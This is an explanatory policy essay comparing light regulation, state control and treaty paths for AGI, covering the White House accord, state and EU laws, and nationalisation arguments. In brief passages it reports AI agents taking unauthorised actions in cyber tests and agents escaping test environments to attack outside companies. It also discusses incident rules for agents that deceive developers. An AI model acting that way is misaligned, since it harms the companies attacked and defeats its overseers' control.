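# Light regulation, state control or treaty: three paths to artificial general intelligence compared

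## The three paths and how to tell them apart

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all non-physical work. Several companies are trying to build it, and governments have broadly three ways to respond. They can let the companies decide what to train and release, under fairly light rules. They can take charge of development themselves. Or they can agree with other governments on limits that apply to everyone. Writers on AI policy draw the lines between these options in different places, so a claim about a "government project" in one work may not apply to what another work calls by that name.

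### AGI and the companies pursuing it

AGI has no generally accepted definition. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) mostly describes it as a system that performs valuable tasks at least as well as a person, across a general range of work and with some autonomy. People could easily disagree about whether a given system fits that description.

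Forecasters need a more precise definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and proven forecasters, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system that a government built and kept for its own agencies would not count as AGI under this definition, because it would not be commercially available. A forecast that uses the definition is therefore partly a forecast about who will build the system. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means AI far more capable than the best humans in essentially every field.

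Frontier developers are the organisations that train the most capable AI models of their time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that explicitly aim to build AI that is better than people at most cognitive tasks.

### Why chips and training runs matter

A frontier model is produced by a training run, in which a data centre full of specialised chips adjusts a vast set of numbers, called the model's weights, for weeks or months until the model performs well. The computing power used is usually called "compute", and frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, according to Barnett and Scher. These chips are hard to make. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* that one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing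 Company, dominates advanced production. The United States cannot control the supply alone, but it can with a handful of allies.

Governments therefore have something physical to act on before and during a training run. They can restrict chip sales, watch data centres or order the run to stop. They have much less control afterwards, because the finished weights are software that the owner can publish or a thief can copy.

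Chip controls may not remain effective. Pavel and colleagues warn that a technical breakthrough could sharply cut the resources that training requires. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 digest of work by its researchers Barnett and Scher, bases its case for chip controls on a "brittle" supply chain and concedes that they would become much less promising if the chain expanded first. Restricted chips may also be getting past the existing controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress for stricter export rules amid allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped restricted chips reach China.

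### Three questions

The three paths differ in who may start or stop a training run, who holds the finished model and decides how to deploy it, and what outside rules bind these actors.

| Path | Who may start or stop training | Who holds and deploys the model | Outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | A company | The company | General law, disclosure duties, voluntary commitments |
| State control | A government | The government, though a contractor may keep a copy | None beyond the state's own law |
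| Treaty-bound development | A company or a government, within agreed limits | Either, within agreed limits | An agreement between states, with checks on compliance |

The United States in late 2026 is a good test case. Companies there decide what to train, and they hold the results. On 29 September six of them, including Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists what the companies promised: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor and an oversight committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Its text leaves room to turn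 the steps into law later, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

Some US states have binding rules. According to Tam's *United States*, a legal briefing for AI developers, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. These rules mostly require developers to disclose information and submit to checks. California cannot currently order the shutdown of a dangerous model, although a state report of 16 November recommended giving officials that power, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

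Outsiders cannot tell whether the United States controls the release of advanced AI models or relies on voluntary safeguards, because the framework that followed Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI remains unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) appears to agree, since it describes a Senate bill requiring approval before any advanced model is released as a formal version of what the administration already does. Tam, by contrast, thinks the administration has largely favoured voluntary safeguards.

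If Conner is right, American companies still choose what to train but need official consent to sell it. This still counts as light regulation, though it is near the limit of that category. The requirement also leaves a gap, because a company can use an unreleased model inside its own laboratories without consent.

### Where state control begins

State control is the hardest path to pin down, because governments can influence companies in so many ways without taking them over. Contracts, shareholdings, export rules and vetoes all do it, and "soft nationalisation" is a common name for the growth of that influence. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, needed a sharper line for a forecasting exercise and drew one in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. Under its test, the US government leads an AI project if it does both of these things:

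- it decides whether and when development of the model starts and stops;
- it acquires the finished model, and so decides how, or whether, to deploy it.

A project can count as state control no matter who owns the laboratory. Officials must have formal authority to start and stop the work, but they may let a company choose the data and technical settings. The company may also keep a copy of the model, as long as the government can use its own copy as it sees fit. IAPS lists five possible forms for such a project: a government-led consortium of laboratories, a single government laboratory, a private project that a government laboratory takes over midway, a contract with one company, and a legal order compelling one company to do the work. In the last two forms, the whole project can run inside a private laboratory.

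Two hypothetical cases show how much the test leaves out. Suppose that the White House receives a daily report on a leading company's training run, and that the president can force the run to stop over safety or security fears. The president never does, and the company trains and deploys its model unhindered. IAPS does not count this as a state-led project, because the government never acquires the model. The president's restraint is beside the point, since the test turns on official authority and not on its use. (IAPS leaves open whether a power to stop runs, with no power to start them, would be authority enough.)

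Now suppose the government plays no part in training, but a law obliges any company whose model has certain features, such as military importance, to hand over a copy. The government gets a model but had no say in whether anyone built it, so this case fails as well.

IAPS accepts, however, that a power to stop training and a compulsory copy could together meet its definition. A country could therefore reach state control through two fairly modest laws, without buying a company or founding a laboratory.

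Several bills in Congress would grant powers similar to the president's stop power, but none is law yet. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* covers a bipartisan bill from July 2026 that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it deems capable of catastrophic harm. The draft SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the current bills, goes further. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The commerce secretary could block a release, and officials could require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within stated bounds. But none of these powers would give the government a model of its own to use, so even this bill is regulation by the IAPS test.

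That seems the right result, because an official who can refuse every release can keep a model off the market but cannot order the company to deploy it for the army. The difference between these powers is smaller in practice, since a company that needs permission for each product has good reason to please whoever grants it. IAPS knowingly divided a continuum into two categories because a sliding scale would have made numerical forecasts difficult.

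The test also has a time limit, because IAPS applied it only to the first "AIR-10", an AI system that makes leading teams' research on AI algorithms ten times faster. In principle, one could check for this by giving some teams ten weeks without recent AI and others one week with the system, then having judges compare the results blind. The IAPS panel put the chance of a state-led project at 34% if an American developer reaches AIR-10 by 2035. That figure excludes cases where a government takes over the finished system or builds a more powerful successor, though people would probably call both nationalised AI.

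### Two other ways of dividing the field

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit whose main concern is catastrophe from smarter-than-human AI. They describe four trajectories. Under *Light-Touch*, governments mostly leave AI to companies. In a *US National Project*, the US government takes increasingly direct control of domestic development, keeps the technology from rivals and races to superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage over other states. Under *Off Switch and Halt*, countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, then probably use them for a moratorium that could last decades. Under *Threat of Sabotage*, rival powers hold back each other's AI by threatening to disrupt it.

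Light-Touch is another name for light regulation. In April 2026, before the June executive order, MIRI described it as similar to the situation at the time.

The National Project is narrower than state control because it is defined partly by its purpose. A government that ran its own AGI programme for medical research, with no aim of dominating anyone, would meet the IAPS definition of state control but not MIRI's description of a National Project. MIRI's description is broader in another respect, because Barnett and Scher allow that government control might consist of championing a particular developer, which could leave the company holding and controlling its model.

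The Halt, likewise, is only one strict kind of treaty. States could instead cap the size of training runs and let everyone continue development below the cap. The table above has no row for sabotage because fear of an attack constrains a developer but is not a rule. Barnett and Scher, who endorse only the Halt, built their scheme to compare dangers, so each of their trajectories includes an aim and a likely ending. This makes the scheme useful for thinking about risk but less useful for classifying what a government has actually done.

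Pavel and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, sort futures by how centralised AGI development is. They tested and revised their scenarios through 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and placed the final eight on a grid. One axis is whether many actors race closely or one has a clear lead. The other is who gains: the United States, its adversaries, neither, or nobody because development stops. They chose scenarios that would have large effects, and do not offer them as predictions.

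Centralised AGI development can be controlled by the state or by a few companies. Pavel and colleagues classify two of their scenarios as centralised. In "The New '90s", the US government directly controls AI development. In "The AGI Coup", a few rich companies, accountable only to themselves, dominate the field, build their systems in haste and lose control of them. The treaty scenario, "The Corked Bottle", is classified as decentralised. In it, an AI accident frightens governments into a treaty that restricts AGI development and opens data centres to international monitoring, but the United States and China both quietly evade it. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", AGI development halts without a treaty because China, fearing it will fall behind for good, takes radical and possibly military action.

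The RAND axis does distinguish between situations that the three questions group together. One company with a long lead and ten closely matched companies both count as light regulation, but the two situations would distribute power very differently and create different pressure to cut corners.

### Mixed cases

Barnett and Scher expect reality to blend their trajectories. Light regulation and state control differ over who trains and holds the models. A treaty sets a limit on whoever does, so it can be combined with either. Private companies could compete within an agreed limit, or two national projects could accept the same limit and inspect each other's data centres. Barnett and Scher also mention that a single collaborative project, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, might continue development after a halt.

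A treaty would still change how a country governs AI at home. No government can credibly promise that nobody on its territory will train above a limit unless it can stop a company that tries. A lightly regulated country that joined would therefore need at least the same power to stop companies as the president in IAPS's hypothetical case, and some way to know what its companies were training.

Countries can also be on different paths. The United States could leave AGI to its companies while China ran a state project, or the other way round. A treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Each country's choice would affect other countries. Barnett and Scher think that a US National Project would alarm foreign governments, and that China might respond by joining the race or by threatening to sabotage the American effort.

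## The case for light regulation

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is a leading American advocate of leaving AI development to companies. His general approach to new technology, known as "permissionless innovation", lets people build and sell something new without asking first and uses the law to deal with any harm afterward. According to *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), applying this approach to AI would limit the government to enforcing existing laws and helping industry regulate itself through voluntary standards. The Trump administration makes much the same case, although its June 2026 order conflicts with that position if Conner is right that the order created de facto licensing.

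### What Thierer and the administration argue

Thierer's first argument is that nobody can tell in advance which AI designs, products or safeguards will work best. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he describes markets as a "discovery process" in which firms try competing ideas and the weaker ones fail. He argues that detailed early rules would replace that process with officials' guesses. He thinks government ownership would be worse, because officials would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He therefore rejects outright nationalisation and milder versions, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of the large AI companies. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025), he had urged Congress to hold off premature AI rules for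 a time.

LawAI accepts that governments have often regulated new technology badly, but it thinks they should keep a wide range of options open if AI might transform society within ten years and nobody knows what it will be able to do. This ignorance still supports Thierer's case against detailed rules on how to build a model, but it is a poor reason to avoid disclosure rules, since these give officials the knowledge they lack.

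The second argument is that rules protect big companies. Compliance has fixed costs, which a large company can absorb more easily than a start-up. Thierer told a House subcommittee that small-business innovation was among the things at stake in AI policy. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a similar argument from Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. At a December debate, Schruers warned that conflicting state rules would cost small firms the most and might drive some services out of certain states. The argument has little force against the California and New York frontier AI laws, which reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but it has more force against laws that apply to every business that uses AI.

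Third, a field of many independent developers spreads power and helps to expose mistakes. If one company's model is biased or unreliable, customers can switch to another, and rivals have an incentive to point out the flaw. No single office decides which models the public may use. Thierer warns that central control of information technology has threatened speech and freedom as well as competition. This seems to be his best argument against state control. It is weaker against a treaty aimed at preventing catastrophe, because if a single failure could harm everyone, each additional developer adds another chance of that failure.

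The last argument is about competition with China. Thierer (2025) told another House subcommittee that he was stunned by how fast China had caught up in AI. If a rival is that close, the United States could lose its lead during months spent waiting for approval. The R Street Institute quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, the president's science adviser describes the administration's AI Action Plan as a strategy for winning the AI race through innovation, infrastructure and international partnerships (Kratsios, 2026). He also praises Trump's repeal of an earlier framework that restricted AI exports.

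Rugaber and colleagues report that in September 2026 Trump said the race would have no "second place", but also that the United States was "leading by a lot". A country with a large lead can more easily spend a few weeks on safety testing than one that is level with its rival. The delay also depends on the type of rule, since publishing a safety policy barely slows a company down, while waiting for a licence might.

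### What holds a company to account

Light regulation still leaves companies subject to general law. In testimony to a House committee, Thierer cited the view that existing discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they do in any other context. Trump made a cruder version of the point in September, saying "we automatically have regulation" through the Justice Department and the FBI. People harmed by a product can also sue the company that made it.

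General law mostly applies after the damage is done, and someone has to work out who caused it, so advocates of light regulation add earlier checks. A developer writes a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Disclosure rules require the developer to publish the framework and report serious incidents. Outside evaluators then test the models or check that the safeguards work. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, does this kind of testing. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, describes how the institute's security team caught AI agents taking unauthorised actions during cyber tests in July.

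Some writers would put more effort into protecting the likely targets. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which Thierer recommends, opposes extraordinary measures such as restrictions on what companies may release, and favors making society more resilient to the cyber and biological dangers that AI might increase. The essay acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for resilience.

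### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The one-page accord of 29 September 2026 is the clearest example of the administration's approach. According to NDTV Profit (2026), Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Sundar Pichai for Google. Trump signed too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

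Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
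4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The first layer applies during training, so on paper it covers even a model that a company never releases. That would help close a gap in the administration's reported licensing system, which does not cover internal use.

But the accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism. NDTV Profit points out that it does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. It also sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A lenient auditor would therefore satisfy its terms as well as a strict one. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they will largely write their own tests.

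The accord leaves room for later legislation, stating only that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). This fits Thierer's preference for learning before legislating, since companies try out the controls first and Congress can then adopt the ones that work. But lawmakers need to see the results to do that, and the accord sends the auditors' reports to the company's own board.

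The administration's other voluntary scheme has a similar problem. In a letter of 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies (ARI, 2026) asked Trump to release the framework under which the government reviews frontier models. They objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access.

### Existing law, from light to heavy

Binding rules for frontier developers vary widely in strictness. The table shows where the main ones stood in early December 2026.

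| Rule | Status | Main duties | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | Four layers of internal and external control | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours and a new oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
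| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, notify the Commission of the most advanced models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or withdrawal from the EU market |

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must explain how they assess and limit such risks. By default, they must also send the state a summary every three months of any assessments of the risks from using models internally. The law protects employees who report dangers.

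A company must follow the framework it publishes. Any signatory of the White House Accord could therefore make its promises binding by copying them into its Californian framework, and the state attorney general could seek a penalty if it broke them.

The company could also remove its commitments later. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for letting developers drop a commitment by publishing a new policy, though they must explain the change within 30 days. More fundamentally, ARI objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and that the law sets no minimum standard, so a company could publish a framework stating that it does almost nothing about these risks. SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk even if it discovers one in a model already on the market.

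The reporting duty is also narrower than it appears. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an AI agent broke out of a test and hacked another company, its developer might not have to report it, unless the agent caused catastrophic damage or deceived the developer in a way that sharply raised the risk of catastrophe. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that state laws may be ill-equipped for such incidents, several of which occurred in 2026.

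**New York.** The RAISE Act was much tougher when the legislature passed it in 2025. ARI praised that version for requiring reasonable safeguards and prohibiting companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) finds it closer to California's law. The maximum penalties fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

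New York kept one important difference, a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules, so the state can update some requirements without passing another law. The office will also evaluate large developers. The act gives victims no new right to sue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains, so enforcement is up to the attorney general.

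**Federal pre-emption.** Congress could replace these state laws with one national standard, as much of the industry wants. The trade group CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue. That figure assumes companies would adopt AI faster, so the estimate is weak evidence for anyone who doubts they would.

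So far, no federal statute overrides state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened some of the broadband funding of states with laws deemed "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides conflicting rules such as Colorado's AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to do this.

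Pressure from Washington has had some effect anyway. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a Republican bill on frontier AI transparency failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally barred states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, announced a rewrite on 19 November that would leave stricter state laws in force. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author. A federal law that weakens California's rules therefore looks unlikely in the near term.

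Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, defends state rules as "laboratories of democracy". This is close to Thierer's own reasoning about markets. If nobody knows the best rules in advance, letting several states try different ones has some value, although companies then have to comply with all of them.

The EU AI Act is the strictest of these laws. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and most of these companies have signed a code of practice on how to do so. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, request access to a model for testing and require companies to reduce risks. It can also restrict the sale of a model or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's limit for one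 violation.

In July the EU postponed some of the act's rules, mainly those for high-risk AI systems, but the enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*.

The Commission has used its new powers cautiously. It prefers to start with technical discussions, and it sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken out of tests. It plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January,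 according to Bloomberg's sources in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

That case could show how far the act reaches. Some lawyers think the act covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission may also lack the staff to enforce the rules. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report recommending at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

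Even under the EU's rules, companies decide whether to train a model. The Commission can keep a dangerous model out of Europe, but an American developer could continue to use it at home.

### Who pays for a catastrophe

The main objection to light regulation is that a company does not bear the full cost of a catastrophe it causes. Economists call the part that falls on others an externality. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent harms larger than that.

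Suppose a developer worth $200 billion could spend $3 billion on a safeguard that cuts the chance of an accident doing $2 trillion of damage by one percentage point. The safeguard would prevent $20 billion of expected harm to society, so it is worth buying. But it would save the company at most $2 billion in expected losses, because bankruptcy caps what the company can lose at $200 billion. A company that cared only about its owners' money would skip the safeguard, even if the courts worked perfectly.

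Defenders of light regulation can reply that liability works for most harms. The largest developers could pay for an accident that caused $1 billion in damage, which Californian law already classes as a catastrophe, and SB 53 preserves people's existing rights to sue. The prospect of paying gives these companies an incentive to be careful. But victims have to prove their case. Someone whose hospital shut down after a cyberattack would need to trace the attack to a particular model and show that its developer was at fault, even though a criminal may have chosen the target. Lawsuits also cannot compensate the victims of a disaster that kills most people.

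Insurance could turn a distant risk into a yearly cost for AI developers. An insurer with its own money at stake would want to inspect a developer's safeguards, and could charge careless developers more. This private regulation would suit Thierer's preference for decentralised decisions. However, insurers usually set prices from past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. They also cap payouts, so the largest losses would remain uncovered. Neither SB 53 nor the White House Accord requires developers to buy insurance.

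Reputation can work faster than either. Customers may leave a company after an embarrassing failure, and a developer that sells to banks or hospitals has a lot to lose. This gives companies a reason to prevent small, visible failures, which may reveal larger dangers in time. Reputation does much less to prevent a disaster with no warning signs, because the punishment would come too late. A company close to collapse may also care little about its reputation.

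All three replies depend on outsiders knowing what goes wrong inside the companies, but California exempts critical incident reports from its public records law and, from January 2027, will publish only anonymised summaries. Secrecy may protect security and encourage candour, but it also prevents customers, insurers and victims from learning which company had the accident.

Lawmakers could strengthen these incentives and still leave companies in charge of development. They could publish more of the incident reports, make insurance compulsory or make it easier for victims to sue. Lau and colleagues note that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called in November for mandatory incident reporting and AI liability rules. The group also wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. For harms too large for any company to pay for,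 this power is more useful than a lawsuit because officials can use it before an accident.

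## The case for state control

Some writers want a government to build AGI, or to direct whoever does, partly because lawsuits and insurance cannot make a company bear the full cost of the worst accidents it might cause. Others worry more that China will steal or outbuild American AI, and still others object on principle to private ownership of so much power. All three groups recommend state control, but they might not design the same project.

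### National security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, makes the best-known security argument in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. He therefore puts superintelligence in the same class as nuclear weapons.

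Leopold Aschenbrenner's most concrete worry is that a model's weights will be stolen. He thinks no private company could stop Chinese intelligence if it made stealing them its top priority. Adequate security would mean vetting researchers, monitoring them constantly, moving them into facilities built for classified work and guarding the data centres. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), China has almost certainly already penetrated every leading American laboratory.

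Public evidence suggests that China has not stolen a leading American model and put it to use. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, testified to a House committee in April 2026 that China's best models still trailed American ones by several months or more. Using a stolen model should have closed that gap. Theft of research methods is harder to rule out, and could help explain why the gap is so small.

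Even a severe threat of theft is a better argument for government protection than for government control. Intelligence agencies could vet staff and defend data centres while companies kept deciding what to train. Aschenbrenner would probably reply that a company under such heavy guard is effectively already a defence project. But a single project puts every secret in one place. The wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had military security, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its designs to the Soviet Union.

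The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. The commission defined AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which many writers would call superintelligence.

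The commission recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and fund those contracts. It also recommended that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. Neither action concerns safety. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Those details would determine whether the project was state-led, with officials able to start and stop training, or a subsidy that only paid companies to move faster.

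It is unclear whether the commission still wants the project. Its 2025 priorities began with a new agency for export controls and sanctions, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, and its recommendation on the race in AI and other advanced technologies is in a classified annex.

### Fewer developers, better guarded

Part of the safety argument for state control is that one project creates fewer chances for a catastrophe than several do. If five companies each run an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. A single, equally careful project would run a 2% risk. However, if haste raised that project's risk above 9.6%, the country would be safer with the five companies.

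A single project may be more careful than competing companies. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out that such a project could adopt one set of conditions for stopping work without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. Companies do have that worry, and she notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead.

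Aschenbrenner adds that the leading country may want to use some of its lead to solve safety problems, which competing companies could do only if they all slowed down together. He also thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow once AI systems were rapidly improving their successors. Officials might have to decide within days whether ambiguous test results justified a three-month delay, while intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen the current model.

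He admits that he is not confident a government would handle this well, and his own account of the atomic bomb gives reason for doubt. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, an official committee took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi just $6,000 for his research. Fermi's colleague Leo Szilard believed that slow officials had delayed the bomb by at least a year.

Merging the American developers would also do nothing about foreign ones. If the government merged the companies to beat China, it would have much the same motive to cut corners as they had.

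### Public ownership

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the public cannot leave to a few oligarchs. Some readers thought he wanted a bailout, so he then wrote *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), which proposes paying the owners nothing. His argument is about sovereignty, and he thinks elected governments should control AI whether or not they would build safer models.

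Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, reaches a similar view by analogy with arms control. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, he notes that Anthropic's chief executive has compared the most powerful future systems to nuclear material. Governments do not let companies own nuclear weapons, so Daalder sees no reason to let companies own such systems. He was writing in the summer of 2026, just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and attacked outside companies.

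Daalder suggests the European Union buy Anthropic, an idea he admits sounds outlandish. He cites estimates that the company's stock market listing could raise a trillion dollars or more, several times the EU's annual budget. The United States can also block foreign purchases of American companies on security grounds, and would have strong reasons to block this one.

State control might not satisfy people who want power to be less concentrated, because it could simply move the decision to release a dangerous AI model from one individual to another. In the nuclear case, an American president can order a strike without anyone else's consent. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares that authority to the power of AI company chiefs to release dangerous models, and mentions polling in which most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

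Aschenbrenner replies that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI companies failed their first test. But the restraints on government work badly when a project is secret. He notes that even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's senior officials.

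### How well the Manhattan Project fits

The Trump administration also compares AI efforts to the Manhattan Project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. According to Adam Tooze's *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), the White House has likened the Genesis Mission, its programme for using AI in scientific research, to the original.

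The biggest difference between the atomic project and AI is who started the work. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* stresses that the government initiated the atomic project, oversaw all of it and understood the science. With AI, companies already employ most of the leading researchers and control most of the computing power. A government that wanted its own project would first have to persuade or coerce those companies.

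Unlike the bomb, which had a single customer, AI also has millions of paying customers. Aschenbrenner expects companies to sell civilian versions once the initial danger has passed, much as Boeing built airliners after building bombers. But he concedes that no American company is allowed to possess a finished nuclear weapon, so his plan would leave private firms with far more than the nuclear precedent does.

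A reader who replied to Daalder thought the nuclear comparison also failed because AI has no equivalent of the scarce fissile material and large, visible plants that nuclear controls depend on. That objection is too strong for training, which depends on scarce chips, but it is fair for a finished model, since no inspector can recover every stolen copy.

The Manhattan Project also shows the danger of misjudging a rival's progress. Hastings-Woodhouse recounts that several of its scientists later blamed its haste on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. The project accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere. She compares these misjudgments with the panic in January 2025 over R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Later analysis suggested that R1 performed roughly as existing trends would have predicted.

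Large defence programmes also create their own supporters. Tooze cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of this went to contractors, who worked hard to keep officials in Washington alarmed.

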